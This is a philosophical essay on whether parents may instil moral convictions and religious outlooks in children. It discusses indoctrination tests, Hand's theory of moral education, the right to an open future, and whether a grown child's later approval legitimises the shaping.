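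Whether using guilt or shame is manipulative therefore depends partly on culture. In a family where visiting grandparents is a serious duty, a mother who says "Grandpa will think you don't respect him" may be telling her daughter the truth, and the guilt fits. Where everyone treats visits as optional, the same sentence may be a wild exaggeration. Culture matters less when a mother refuses to speak to her daughter until she agrees to go. The silence may hurt less where other mothers do the same, but it works by using a seven-year-old's need for her mother, which is as strong in Seoul as in Chicago.

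## May parents instil moral convictions before a child can weigh the reasons?

A parent who tells a girl that she has made a boy cry is also teaching her that it is wrong to make people cry. Much of this teaching comes before a child can judge whether it is right. Suppose a two-year-old hits her baby brother. Her father catches her hand, says "No hitting" and comforts the baby. He may add that hitting hurts, but he isn't relying on the explanation. He wants her to feel that hitting people is out of the question, and if he succeeds, she will be firmly against it years before she can ask whether there is a good reason to be.

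The philosopher of education R. S. Peters, drawing on Aristotle, described a paradox of moral education in *Reason and Habit* (1974). People should act well because they understand why, but children can't yet understand in the years that form them most, so they have to "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Peters worried that the wrong sort of training would stunt the ability to reason that it was supposed to prepare children for. For example, a girl who has obeyed without question for ten years may not start asking questions at eleven.

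Harðarson (2021), in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection*, notes that the paradox of moral education is a dilemma rather than a logical paradox, and that Aristotle never explained in detail how habit leads to autonomy. Vigani, in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, replies that the problem rests on a misreading, because habits can help people see situations correctly. For example, a boy who is used to sharing his crisps may be quicker to notice a child who has none.

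Peters's own answer was that habits can be intelligent. Abdullayeva (2020), in *Educating for Autonomy*, gives the example of someone who takes off their shoes at the front door without thinking but can explain that it keeps the floor clean. The girl with the spoon could acquire her habit in the same way. If she learns that hitting is wrong because it hurts, she may work out at five that she shouldn't bite either.

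But someone else still chose the habit. Abdullayeva objects that a woman with a religious upbringing may defend her convictions skilfully and adapt them to new situations, though her parents and teachers chose all of them. Parents can instil even the habit of questioning. John Stuart Mill's father trained him from early childhood to reason about everything, and during a depression Mill came to feel that this habit was alien to him. But if being instilled by others is enough to make a conviction not one's own, no upbringing could produce convictions that are one's own. It seems more useful to ask which kinds of training leave a child able to change her mind later.

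### Four tests of indoctrination

The debate about indoctrination is largely about whether parents may instil moral convictions before a child can weigh the reasons. Lopez (2013), in *The Nature of Indoctrination and Its Role in a Proper Education*, reviews attempts to define indoctrination by its content, method, intention or result.

Antony Flew defined indoctrination by its content, as instilling ideological beliefs that are false or not known to be true. Lopez imagines a medieval scholar who teaches that the earth is the centre of the universe, because the available evidence supports it. The claim is false and the Church's theology depends on it, so by Flew's definition the scholar is indoctrinating his pupils, even though he hopes they will grow up to investigate nature as he does. The definition also leaves out a parent who drills in a well-established truth so hard that the child could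 never reconsider it.

If indoctrination is defined by its method, rote learning is hard to classify. Some progressive educators condemn it, while I. A. Snook thought it unavoidable and therefore not indoctrination. The problem is worse with small children. The father in the kitchen relies on tone of voice, repetition and a firm grip, and if every method that doesn't appeal to reason is indoctrination, then so is nearly all early moral teaching.

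Snook preferred an intention test, on which the indoctrinator wants the pupil to believe something regardless of the evidence. John White similarly says that the indoctrinator is trying to prevent reflection. By this test, the father and the medieval scholar are not indoctrinators, and neither is a mother who sincerely wants her son to think for himself but looks so hurt whenever he disagrees with her that he stops disagreeing. Hand (2018), in *Moral education and indoctrination*, replies to White that stopping people from thinking for themselves is just as bad when it is accidental.

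Hand therefore uses an outcome test, which counts teaching as indoctrination if it leaves people holding beliefs on some basis other than evidence and argument. Counter-evidence has little effect on such beliefs, so they are hard to correct. Lopez objects that a blow to the head could have the same result, though nobody would have indoctrinated the victim. Requiring that someone did some teaching excludes the blow, but it doesn't settle the case of the scholar's pupils. If one becomes a zealot and another doesn't, the same lessons indoctrinated only one of them. That isn't absurd, since the same lesson can also bore only one of them. But it means parents can't always tell at the time whether they are indoctrinating a child, so the test is a poor guide to how much to blame them.

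The outcome test still seems the best of the four, because it identifies what people fear, a mind that evidence can't change. It also distinguishes indoctrination from manipulation. On Noggle's trickery account, parents who pass on only what they believe aren't manipulating their children, but they may well be indoctrinating them. The parent who lies about the playground closing is manipulating the child but not indoctrinating her, because she will drop the belief as soon as she reads the sign.

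### Hand on formation and inquiry

Hand's *A Theory of Moral Education* tries to show how adults can give children moral commitments without indoctrinating them, even though reasonable people disagree about morality. Hand distinguishes moral formation, which shapes a child's intentions, feelings and habits, from moral inquiry, in which people investigate whether moral standards are justified. The father with the spoon is practising moral formation. If his daughter asks at eight why hitting is wrong when lions do it, they can begin a moral inquiry.

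Formation aims at what Hand calls subscribing to a standard. Someone subscribes to "do not hit" if she intends not to hit, usually doesn't, and feels bad when she does. Her subscription is moral if she also wants everyone else to comply and supports some penalty for those who don't. Because we hold everyone to moral standards, Hand thinks those standards need a sound justification.

Hand's justification starts from three facts. People are roughly equal in strength and intelligence, so each has a chance of winning a fight. They care less about strangers than about themselves and their families. And there isn't enough of everything to go round. Groups are therefore always prone to conflict and failures of cooperation. Hand, following David Copp, calls this the problem of sociality. Sympathy and self-interest help, but not reliably, so everyone has reason to want people to subscribe to some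 basic standards. These forbid killing, harming, stealing, lying and cheating, and require people to be fair, keep promises and help those in need.

White objected that a pupil could accept Hand's argument and still steal sweets, since one theft won't bring down society. Hand answers that her habits and her aversion to guilt should stop her in the moment, while the argument is meant for calmer times, when she wonders whether to keep those habits at all. She might then decide to fake them, but he thinks this is a bad plan because it would fail if everyone tried it, is exhausting to keep up in front of family and friends, and appeals only to someone who doesn't care about the people she harms. The last reason is the most convincing, though it depends on her having some sympathy, which early upbringing affects.

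In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, Hand sorts standards into three classes. A standard is justified if there is decisively good reason to subscribe to it, unjustified if there is decisively good reason not to, and controversial if the arguments are inconclusive. Hand says adults should try to persuade children to accept justified standards and reject unjustified ones, but should teach only the arguments about controversial ones. If the evidence for a belief is inconclusive, reason alone won't reliably produce it, so an adult who is determined to instil it has to add manipulation or emotional pressure.

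Formation also works without reasons at first, so it may seem to be indoctrination even when the standard is sound. Hand answers that formation is defensible only alongside inquiry. The girl's aversion to hitting comes first, but there is a good argument against hitting, and when she is old enough to follow it, she can base her conviction on it. A conviction with no good argument behind it will always depend on whatever pressure produced it.

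This works only if the early feelings leave the child able to judge the argument fairly. Lopez argues that indoctrination concerns values at least as much as beliefs, and that it changes what people will accept as evidence. A child who has learned to find something disgusting may treat the disgust as proof that it is wrong. Clayton and Stevens call Hand's focus on reasonable disagreement a red herring. This seems right in one respect, because a parent can instil even an undisputed standard so rigidly that the child never really considers the reasons for it.

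### Hitting, meat and sex

"Do not hit" is the easiest case for the theory. The argument from the problem of sociality supports the rule, the baby needs protection now, and the girl will be able to understand the reason within a few years. Some applications are still disputed, such as whether she may hit back when a bigger child has her pinned to the ground. Sprod (2020), in *Direction in a community of ethical inquiry*, argues that moral standards can't be sharply divided into justified, controversial and unjustified. A parent can reply that a rule may be settled for central cases even if others are disputed, and can firmly forbid hitting the baby while admitting to being unsure about hitting back.

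Hand gives "do not eat meat" as an example of a controversial standard. A teacher can present both sides without endorsing either, but a parent has to decide whether to feed the child meat. By the age of four, the child will be used to either eating meat or not eating it, so parents have no neutral option.

Under Hand's definition of moral subscription, parents can teach a habit without instilling a full moral conviction. Vegetarian parents can serve lentils, explain to their daughter why they don't eat animals, and add that her aunt has thought about it and disagrees. She then learns the habit without being taught to condemn everyone who eats differently. If they tell her that people who eat ham are murderers, they are trying to give her a full moral conviction on a question that the arguments don't settle. Meat-eating parents can make the same mistake by mocking every doubt their child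 has about where ham comes from.

Sexual ethics is more divisive. Hand classes prohibitions on masturbation and homosexual acts as unjustified, but many religious parents would call them justified. Not all of sexual ethics is in dispute, though. The rule against pressuring someone into sex follows from the rule against harming people, and parents can begin teaching it early by stopping a tickling game when a child says stop. Whether parents may pass on a contested outlook as a whole is a separate question.

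Suppose a four-year-old boy puts his hand down his trousers at the dinner table. His mother could say "That's private, do it in your room", which teaches manners. Or she could recoil and call it filthy, which may leave him ashamed long after he has forgotten the dinner. Hand objects to Tillson's proposal that moral education should help children bring their moral intuitions into a coherent whole. He describes a child whose upbringing has made her morally appalled by masturbation, premarital sex and homosexuality. She may easily make her views consistent with each other, but that doesn't justify any of them. Tillson concedes that children who start from different intuitions may end up with different systems. As Hand says, early formation decides much of what those intuitions are.

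### Who decides which standards are sound?

The boy's mother may be as certain that masturbation is wrong as the father is that hitting is wrong. If parents may instil any sound standard, and they judge for themselves which standards are sound, the theory seems to let them instil anything they feel strongly about.

Hand answers by distinguishing personal convictions from warranted beliefs. A belief is warranted if there is decisively good reason for it, however confident its holder is. So a mother who instils a baseless prohibition is indoctrinating her son even if she has never doubted it. This is a good answer to the charge that the theory lets parents instil whatever they believe, but it doesn't help the mother find out that she is wrong.

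*Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* argues that Hand expects too much objectivity of teachers, who are prone to motivated reasoning and bias towards their own side. *Moving beyond rationalistic responses to the concern about indoctrination in moral education* adds that his justification fails by its own standards and may lead teachers to indoctrinate without noticing. Ferkany (2018), in *Review of A Theory of Moral Education*, counts parents among the moral educators who face Hand's problem. Parents seem even more exposed to bias than teachers, since teachers have colleagues and a syllabus, and their pupils' parents may complain.

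The problem of sociality gives parents a rough check. They can ask whether their reason for a standard would matter to anyone who wanted to live peacefully with other people, whatever else that person believed. The father's reason passes easily. The mother would have to say whom her son is harming, and she would struggle to do so without appealing to a view that many reasonable people reject. Because a determined parent can stretch the word "harm" to cover nearly anything, the check works best when someone outside the family applies it too.

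Letting children explore moral questions for themselves is a further safeguard, provided that the parent is honest. Hand thinks that children can usefully investigate a question that adults have already settled, as long as it feels open to them. He endorses the philosopher Laurance Splitter's advice to create an "illusion of unsettlement" in the classroom, which sounds like Rousseau's tutor pretending to be lost in the woods. Hand compares it to a maths lesson, where the teacher steers pupils towards an answer without telling them what it is. But the maths teacher is open about having the answer. A father who tells his daughter "I think there's a good reason not to steal. Can you find it?" is being just as open. If he pretends not to know whether stealing is wrong, he is deceiving her, even if every argument he leads her to is sound.

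### Gentle but total conditioning

The philosophers Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers ask when the motives that education instils are truly a person's own, and they answer by considering what sort of adult the training produces. They argue that a young child's motives can't be authentic in themselves, because she has no earlier self that could have chosen them. Her motives are authentic only in relation to her future, if they leave her able to become a morally responsible agent.

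Abdullayeva quotes Cuypers's 2009 version, which has three conditions. The child's first values and beliefs must include whatever she will need to be responsible for her later actions, they must include nothing that would undermine that responsibility, and the way she acquired them must not undermine it either. Responsibility here requires knowing right from wrong, having control over what one does, and acting on values of one's own.

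Haji and Cuypers's proposal is stricter than Noggle's view. Noggle argues that a child's first settled self is authentic however it came about, because the upbringing didn't replace another self. He accepts that this applies to Edgar, whose crime-boss father raises him to be violent, and to Olivia, whose upbringing leaves her wanting to be subservient to men. On Haji and Cuypers's proposal, Olivia's upbringing is objectionable if she could never resist that wish. What the father with the spoon does is clearly acceptable, because a child who never learned to restrain herself would have less control over her actions as an adult.

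Suppose two parents condition their daughter completely but kindly. They never lie to her, smack her or turn cold. Through songs, stories and well-timed affection, they make her so honest that by twenty she can't seriously consider telling a lie. One night a friend hides in her flat from a violent ex-boyfriend, who knocks and asks whether the friend is there. If the daughter sees that she should lie but still can't, she lacks control, and her upbringing fails the test.

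Better conditioning would remove the conflict. Giesinger's *Erziehung zur Authentizität* (2011) describes a child who acquires both a desire and a lasting identification with it. The daughter would then be glad that she can't lie, and she would be doing what she really wants. On Harry Frankfurt's account of free will, she would be responsible for what she does. Cuypers wants to resist that conclusion, but Giesinger points out that this would require a stricter view of responsibility, which Frankfurt's followers reject.

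The parents could do better still, and condition her to lie in exactly the cases where lying is right. She would then know right from wrong, act on her judgement and handle new situations well. She would seem to meet all three conditions, although her parents had settled everything she would ever value. (She would also approve of how they raised her, which is a problem for any view that relies on the grown child's approval.)

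Her upbringing fails only if responsible agency includes the ability to revise one's basic values in response to reasons, in which case total conditioning fails by definition. Responsible agency probably should include this ability, because her parents may have been wrong about something and she could otherwise never discover it. She could have the ability and still be incapable of some acts. Most decent adults couldn't bring themselves to torture a cat, but they can listen to an argument for doing so and say what is wrong with it.

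Giesinger thinks indoctrination also wrongs the child at the time, whatever adult she becomes, because it leaves no room for the will she already has. A parent can respect that will without giving in to it. The father can hold on to the spoon and still listen to his daughter's complaint that the baby chewed her book.

### Can sound content excuse a manipulative method?

The answer depends on what makes a method manipulative. If manipulation is any influence that bypasses reason, then a parent who spends months holding a girl's hand and saying "No hitting" so that she won't hit her baby brother is manipulating her, or close to it. In that case, the soundness of the rule helps make the method acceptable, because the baby needs protection before his sister can understand ethics. But the training must also leave her able to question the rule later.

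On the trickery account, the father isn't manipulating her, since he believes what he is teaching her. It would be different if he told her that the police take away children who hit, or if he refused to speak to her until bedtime. Even a good rule gives him very little excuse for doing either, because she may drop it when she stops believing in the threat behind it.

He also needs such methods less than a parent with a bad rule does. He can hold the spoon out of reach and truthfully say that it hurts, whereas the mother who wants her son to think masturbation is filthy may have to rely on disgust, because her arguments won't hold up when the boy questions them.

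## May parents steer a child towards their own religion or way of life?

A father who teaches his daughter not to hit can give a reason that almost anyone would accept. If he teaches her to say grace before supper, his reason is that there is a God to thank, which many thoughtful people doubt. Philosophers use the term *comprehensive view* for a religion, an atheist outlook or any other contested view of how to live. Hohl counts veganism as one, along with enthusiastic meat-eating and the belief that people should value hard work above pleasure.

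Sincere teaching isn't manipulation on Noggle's trickery account, so objections to steering a child towards a faith need another basis. Philosophers who object mostly appeal to the child's *independence*, which means that no one else sets the child's ends through coercion or manipulation.

### The common view and the right to an open future

Most people think parents may bring up a child in their religion as long as she can make up her own mind later. This view doesn't require regarding children as property, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents* reports that most contemporary philosophers reject that idea. A girl who goes to the mosque with her parents every week can still read, argue and leave at twenty. She will also know from experience what she is keeping or giving up, which a girl who has only read about Islam won't. Her parents also can't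 raise her without exposing her to some way of life.

In a 1980 essay, Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, which limits what their parents may close off. A baby can't walk, but someone who cut off her legs would violate her right to walk down the street when she is older. Feinberg thought adults must hold many such rights in trust for a child, including the right to choose a religion or an occupation. He discussed a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. A child who leaves school then may be well prepared for life on an Amish farm but for very little else.

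No upbringing can keep every option open. A girl who practises the violin for four hours a day probably won't become a gymnast, but if she does a bit of everything instead, she probably won't become a violinist. The right therefore makes more sense as a claim to an adequate range of options than to the largest possible one. On that reading, parents may send a child to Sunday school, but they may not keep her illiterate or so isolated that she couldn't manage anywhere else.

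### The patient in a coma

Clayton (2013), in *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing*, argues that raising a child in a religion is wrong even if she grows up free to leave it. Hohl describes Clayton's analogy of a surgeon who gives a comatose patient a nose job without her consent. She wakes up with her mind intact and as many options as before. She could pay to have the operation reversed, and she might even like the new nose. But the surgeon still wronged her, because it was her nose and the decision could have waited until she woke up. In Clayton's view, parents who choose a religion for a small child do something similar. She can't consent now but will be able to decide later, so they should wait.

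Clayton also compares parents to the state. Many liberals think the state shouldn't promote or discourage a religion, even if doing so would make its citizens' lives better, because people don't choose their state and it can coerce them. He thinks the same restraint should apply to parents. One difference is that a citizen forced to worship may be acting against her convictions, while a two-year-old has none about religion. Clayton replies that the child will eventually have some, and may then reject what her parents did. According to Progressive Geographies' *Matthew Clayton, Independence for Children* (2025), he argues in his latest book for an upbringing based on ideals and reasons that the child can later accept.

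The restriction applies mainly to parents' motives. In an example that Hohl quotes, two children eat the same meat, one because her parents want her to have a balanced diet and the other because her parents want to make her a carnivore. Only the second child's parents fail to respect her independence. Parents may likewise choose a Catholic school because it is nearby, but not because they believe it teaches the true religion. On this view, it is wrong for parents to use baptism or bedtime prayers to make a child a believer, or to encourage a small child to reject religion.

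Clayton lets parents encourage what the child herself enjoys, even if she might one day disown it, so childhood on his view need not be dreary. If a girl who loves dancing later becomes a puritan who thinks dancing ungodly, her parents won't have wronged her by encouraging it, even if they saw the change coming, because they weren't trying to fit her life to a doctrine. Clayton also requires parents to teach justice and basic morality. He thinks they can probably teach evolution too, since citizens need reliable science to make decisions about things like health. He concedes that some parents will have to hold back from promoting a way of life that would have been good for their child.

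The analogy is a good argument against the idea that a choice is harmless if the person can reverse it later, but it is less useful as a guide to what parents should do instead. If the surgeon does nothing, the patient wakes up with her own nose, but a daughter whose parents do nothing about her values still gets values from her friends, her teachers and her phone before she turns eighteen. Hohl adds that children, unlike a patient in a coma, argue back and form their values during the very years when their parents are supposed to be waiting.

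### Sharing a faith without steering

Swift, in *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking why children should be raised by parents rather than in state orphanages or by robots. He answers that children need a loving, lasting relationship with particular adults who also have authority over them, and that many adults flourish by providing it. As parents, people have only the rights that this relationship requires.

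A close relationship between parent and child requires a good deal of openness. A mother who hid her faith from her son, checking every sentence before she spoke, would be keeping him at a distance. She may therefore pray in front of him, and take him to church so that he learns who she is and what she cares about. If he later rejects her religion, understanding how she sees the world may help him stay close to her. Swift thinks one visit is hardly enough, but that weekly visits for many years go well beyond what the relationship needs. She may even have him pray with her for a while, much as a parent who loves Beethoven may make a child sit through a concert. She may hope that he will come to believe, but making him believe must not be her reason for taking him to church.

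*Family Values Reconsidered* (Brighouse and Swift, 2017) distinguishes between revealing one's values spontaneously, revealing them deliberately, and aiming to influence the child's values. Few parents could keep these motives apart. A mother who wants her son to know her, and also longs for him to share her faith, may not know which motive leads her to take him to church, and he hears the same hymns whatever her motive is.

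The philosopher Andrée-Anne Cormier suggests that some religious parents can connect authentically with their child only by bringing the child into their faith. In reply, Brighouse and Swift imagine a grown child who tells her parents she understands that, given their beliefs, teaching her to believe in the Bible was the only way they could be close. Brighouse and Swift still think something is wrong with the parents' beliefs. This seems right, because otherwise the relationship would justify whatever a parent happened to need from it. For example, a father who could feel close to his son only if the son played football would not gain the right to make him play.

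### The case for more shaping

Tim Fowler argues that parents are responsible for their children's wellbeing, and that something will influence a child's values whether or not her parents do. If they don't, she may fall for consumer culture and lead an empty life. Andrew Franklin-Hall adds that parents bear much of the responsibility for the views their children come to hold, so they may guide their children towards what they themselves believe to be true. This argument has some force, because if a mother thought gambling ruined lives, it would be odd to praise her for keeping quiet about it out of respect for her son's independence.

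But an argument from wellbeing can't give every parent the same permission. Clayton points out that it depends on what is good for the child, or on what the evidence suggests is good for her, not on what her parents believe. If a Christian life is good for her, the argument supports Christian parents and counts against atheist ones, and the reverse holds if it is bad for her. Most people who defend parents' freedom to pass on a religion want to defend both sets of parents. Franklin-Hall's argument covers both, since it starts from what parents believe, but without further limits it also covers parents whose sincere beliefs are dreadful. Hohl accepts that some lives, such as one of mindless consumerism, are clearly worse than others. It is much less clear whether a religious life is better than a secular one, and each side may think the other's upbringing harms the child.

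Colin Macleod argues that part of what makes raising children worthwhile for parents is the prospect of passing on their ideals, which he calls creative self-extension. He concludes that parents may "provisionally privilege" their own outlook, for example by taking their daughter only to their own temple. But they must not endanger her developing autonomy, shield her from other influences or protect their view from scrutiny.

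Swift finds this kind of argument self-serving, because it treats a child as a means to her parents' ends. People can extend themselves in ways that don't involve authority over another person, such as writing a book or founding a choir. This is a good objection to Macleod's reason, but it doesn't show that the conduct he permits is wrong. Parents might be free to take their daughter to the temple simply because doing so violates none of her claims.

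### Influencing and controlling

Hohl agrees with Clayton that independence matters and that the common view neglects it. But she argues that parents can respect a child's independence while trying to convince the child of their own view *because* they believe it.

Hohl argues that it is generally fine to try to persuade an adult friend to become a Buddhist, provided that you don't coerce or manipulate her, so persuasion as such doesn't violate anyone's independence. Clayton thinks that it does when the listener is a young child, who can't properly assess what she hears. Hohl replies that a child can partly assess it, and that she helps form her own values by asking questions and demanding reasons. A parent can therefore influence a child without controlling her. Influence here means presenting a view as better than the others while leaving the child free to reject it, whereas control means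 trying to make sure that she adopts it.

Hohl gives five conditions that show which of these a parent is doing:

- The parent encourages the child to ask questions and reflect.
- The parent describes the different views truthfully.
- The parent doesn't punish the child for disagreeing.
- The parent doesn't tell the child to make an outward show of allegiance.
- The parent respects values that differ from the parent's own.

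A parent who breaks any one of these fails to respect the child's independence. Even a parent who meets all five may not teach views that harm children or views that require parents to teach in an authoritarian way.

Influence and control may look similar, because anyone who argues for a view is trying to make the listener more likely to accept it. The difference becomes clearer when the argument fails. Suppose a father explains why he believes in God, and his daughter isn't persuaded. He can leave it there, and perhaps try again in a year. If he stops her pocket money instead, or tells her that atheists are all miserable, he is trying to control her.

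Suppose a father has read that the children of relaxed, open-minded believers are the most likely to keep their faith. He invites questions and speaks warmly of other religions because he expects this to keep his daughter in the faith. He seems to meet all five conditions, yet he is trying to settle what she will believe. Hohl thinks the wrong lies in the parent's intention, so she would have to say that he isn't respecting his daughter's independence. That may sound harsh, since he treats his daughter well and she couldn't tell him apart from a sincerely open-minded father.

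### Monopolies of influence

Because parents have so much power over children, Hohl adds a background condition that parents must make sure their child spends significant time with other adults whose influence they don't control, such as neighbours, relatives or family friends. A godmother who is known to share the parents' faith doesn't count. Most adults feel awkward about discussing God with other people's children, so parents will probably have to give them permission. Parents can and should keep out anyone who teaches harmful views, for instance that adults ought to hit children, but they must not keep someone out just because they think that person is wrong about religion.

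In *Enabling children to learn from religions whilst respecting their rights*, Gheaus (2024) proposes that every child should have chances to visit the places of worship of several religions, with believers who advocate for their faith, and to hear from militant atheists. She would bar the advocates from using coercion, deceit or manipulation, which rules out bribes, direct appeals to guilt or the fear of death, and presenting highly controversial factual claims as certain.

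Gheaus had a childhood rather like this in Romania. Her parents hoped she would share their religious beliefs, a neighbour took her to church, and a grandmother of a different religion took her to worship in the summers. At school, a teacher of the history of religion argued for each faith in turn. She also met many atheists. Nobody required her to adopt any of these views, and she thinks the experience enriched her understanding of the world. One childhood isn't enough to show that the method works in general, but the reasoning behind it is plausible. A child who hears several confident adults contradict one another can't treat confidence as proof, and has to do some of the thinking herself.

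### Three families

Suppose two devout Christians have a seven-year-old son. Hohl's conditions allow them to read him Bible stories, tell him why they believe them, and try to answer questions like "Who made God?" If he doesn't want to say grace and his parents make him, they are enforcing a show of allegiance, but they can ask him to sit quietly until they have finished, which is only good manners. Church is more difficult because they can't leave him at home alone, but they could bring him along and let him read a comic during the creed. Hohl rules out sending him to a religious school in order to make him adopt their faith, so many devout families would have to change what they do.

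Suppose a mother thinks religion is a delusion. She may say so to her daughter and explain why. But if she rolls her eyes whenever Granny mentions church, she isn't respecting other values, and a daughter who sees this is unlikely to ask her a serious question about God. If she says "Nobody clever believes that stuff", she also breaks the condition of truthfulness, because the claim is false and she probably knows it. She might find it hardest to let Granny make her case, but Hohl holds that an atheist parent must allow another adult to argue for Christianity, and may then argue back.

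Vegan parents don't have to buy or cook ham for a daughter who disagrees with them, because declining to do so isn't a punishment. Their choice is harder when she is eight and wants to eat sausages at a friend's barbecue. If they stop her seeing the friend, or refuse to speak to her all evening, they are punishing her for disagreeing. A film of a slaughterhouse may be truthful, but if they show her one, they should ask themselves whether they want to inform her or to horrify her so much that she can't think.

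Vegan parents also have a reply that the other two families can't make so easily. They think eating animals is no more their daughter's own business than hitting her baby brother would be. Clayton himself holds that a person's claim to independence lapses when she is about to commit a serious injustice. If killing animals for food is a serious injustice, vegan parents may be as firm about eating meat as other parents are about hitting. Hohl and Clayton avoid this conclusion by treating the ethics of meat as a matter of reasonable disagreement. That describes the present debate fairly, but educated people once disagreed about slavery too, and parents who refused to be neutral about it were right.

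### Children learn the practice before the argument

A girl who has held hands and said "Amen" every evening since she was two is a sort of Christian before she can ask whether God exists. Hohl agrees that this kind of conditioning doesn't meet her conditions. She allows families to celebrate Christmas or eat traditional meals, since they can do so without trying to make a child believe anything, and she calls her own upbringing "culturally Protestant". That doesn't help a devout family much, because for them grace is a prayer and not just a custom, and they can hardly exclude a two-year-old every time they say it.

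Gheaus is more relaxed about practice, because she thinks it is a large part of religion, along with beliefs and ways of feeling, such as a sense of the sacred. On her view, a child who learns only the doctrines won't understand the religion, just as nobody understands dancing from a diagram. This is her main disagreement with Tillson, who wants children to learn *about* religions without adults initiating them into any. He worries that a child may acquire false beliefs and keep them even after leaving the religion. Gheaus admits the risk, and grants that music, scents and a crowd praying together may sway children more than they sway adults. She thinks the risk is worth taking as long as no single religion is the child's only influence.

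Secular families, like religious ones, pass on habits before they give reasons. A girl who has never seen anyone pray will probably find prayer strange at fifteen, though nobody has argued against it. No family can avoid this, so a rule against it would condemn all parents. It is more useful to look at how parents respond once a child starts to ask about the habit. They can answer honestly, let her stop joining in, and make sure she knows people who live differently.

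### Can a dependent child disagree?

A six-year-old badly wants to please her parents, so she may feel pressure to agree with them even if they never punish disagreement. The philosopher Daniel Weinstock points out that a parent who shows delight in an activity puts emotional pressure on a child, who will tend to like what her parents like. Brighouse and Swift accept that some of this pressure is unavoidable, and ask only that parents not add to it deliberately. They note that a parent may not mind if a child dislikes cricket, but that it is much harder not to mind if she rejects the parent's religion or politics. A child may also expect her parents to be disappointed when they wouldn't be.

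Hohl's first answer is that control depends on what parents intend, not on how likely the child is to agree with them. This distinguishes influence from control, but it does little to help a child who can't imagine disagreeing. Hohl accepts that the imbalance of power is a serious problem. She argues that parents who provide no other influences knowingly leave a child unlikely to resist their values, which is disrespectful even if they never intended to control her. For the youngest children, then, her account depends heavily on the influence of other adults.

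Those adults may not be enough. Weinstock would rely largely on schools. Brighouse and Swift reply that teachers tend to share the outlook of the people around them, that children prefer friends who resemble them, and that determined parents can prepare a child to resist what she hears at school. Parents can do the same with relatives, for example by letting an uncle visit but telling the child, "We love Uncle Tom, but he's lost," so that she won't take him seriously.

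Swift considers a parent who believes that her son will suffer eternal damnation unless he shares her faith. Suppose she tells him this calmly. She is saying what she believes and isn't threatening to punish him herself, so on a literal reading she may meet all of Hohl's conditions. On Noggle's trickery account, this isn't manipulation either, because she thinks his fear is fitting. Yet few threats could make it harder for a child to weigh reasons, and Gheaus's ban on appealing to the fear of death would presumably forbid it.

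If the mother says nothing, she keeps from her son what she thinks matters most for him, and he may well sense it anyway. Swift concludes that she can't give him the love he needs without exceeding her proper authority, and that every option involves some moral loss. Swift would blame her far less than a parent who saw a son only as one more believer for the faith. She could at least tell the boy that his aunt, who is kind and has thought hard about it, doesn't believe in hell.

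## Does the grown child's approval show that the shaping was legitimate?

Parents defend much of what they do by predicting that the child will later approve. They say that a girl who hates practising the piano will be glad of it at twenty. A mother who warns her son about hell may expect him to thank her one day, and he probably will if he keeps the faith. *Later endorsement* is a person's approval of an influence after it has shaped them. It is an attractive standard for upbringing because it seems to give children a say in how their parents raise them, years before they can have one.

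In *Independence for Children*, Clayton bases his theory of parenting on a version of this idea. He argues that the child must be able to accept her parents' reasons later, whatever outlook she then has, or she may grow up alienated from her upbringing.

In earlier work, Clayton argued for this in three steps. It is morally troubling if a grown woman rejects the religion her parents enrolled her in, so they have a strong reason to avoid that outcome. They can't rule it out, because people who think freely about religion disagree and nobody can predict what she will come to believe. And they can raise her well without enrolling her in any religion. This argument gives a lot of weight to her possible rejection, but it doesn't imply that her approval would be enough to make the enrollment legitimate. Clayton thinks the surgeon who gave a comatose patient a nose job wronged her even if she likes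 her new nose.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin came closer to saying that approval is enough. In 1983, he described parents' control over children as a wager that the children will eventually see its wisdom, and he called this later approval future-oriented consent. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, rejects the idea as it stands but grants its appeal. Parents often have to choose when reasonable people disagree about what is best, for example between home schooling and the local school. Asking what the child will come to think lets parents rely on her values instead of their own. It also works when parents lack the relevant experience, since they can ask adults who grew up in a similar position.

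### Approval that the shaping produces

The grown child's approval is a problematic test of legitimacy because the upbringing helped shape it. John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist who uses something like shock therapy to make a patient give up a philosophical belief. Afterwards she sincerely endorses both her new belief and the treatment. Rawls thought her endorsement had no bearing on whether the psychiatrist was justified. Howard explains that the patient's future gladness is supposed to justify the treatment, but she will be glad because she was treated. This explains her gladness but gives no reason to think the treatment was acceptable.

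But Howard thinks Rawls dismissed later approval too quickly, since every value has some cause. A woman may love music only because her parents made her practise, but she can explain what is good about a Schubert sonata without mentioning them. If her approval rests on reasons she can defend, it isn't worthless just because her parents caused it.

Childhood is a harder case, because Rawls's patient had a settled self before the treatment. *Re-defining an Open Future* (Murdoch, 2014) sets out Joel Feinberg's description of the problem. If a grown woman has determined her own life, she must already have had a self to do it with. She can't have made that self on her own, because that would have taken an earlier self, and so on back to infancy. The same puzzle arises about what is good for her. Parents who want her to be fulfilled should develop her interests, but what will fulfil her depends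 partly on which interests they develop.

Feinberg replied that the reasoning isn't fully circular. No child starts out blank, and a child can begin to influence her character before it is fully formed. One baby hates being held, and another takes everything apart. Sensible parents work with these leanings, and the child contributes more to her own character each year, so by the time she judges her upbringing, her character is partly her own work.

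This reply explains why later approval can count for something, but how much it counts depends on how much room the parents left the child to shape herself. Murdoch suggests that if parents discourage a child's own leanings and shut out other influences, her part in shaping herself may shrink at every stage. Her approval would then count for less the more thoroughly they had influenced her. The reply also assumes that the child's contributions are her own. Rousseau's Émile constantly contributes to his own upbringing, but his tutor has arranged for him to want what the tutor wants.

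### Being glad later

Even without conditioning, people can be reasonably glad of choices that they shouldn't have made. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with an evening when she could either work on a paper or go to a film. She realises that she'll be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should work. This seems to be good reasoning.

She then imagines a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl has one, she will love her child and won't wish she had waited, so by the same reasoning she should go ahead. Harman's other main example is a couple whose baby son is deaf. They could give him a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the hearing nerve. If they don't, he will probably grow up happy, with friendships and interests shaped by his deafness. He and his parents will then be glad they didn't give him the implant.

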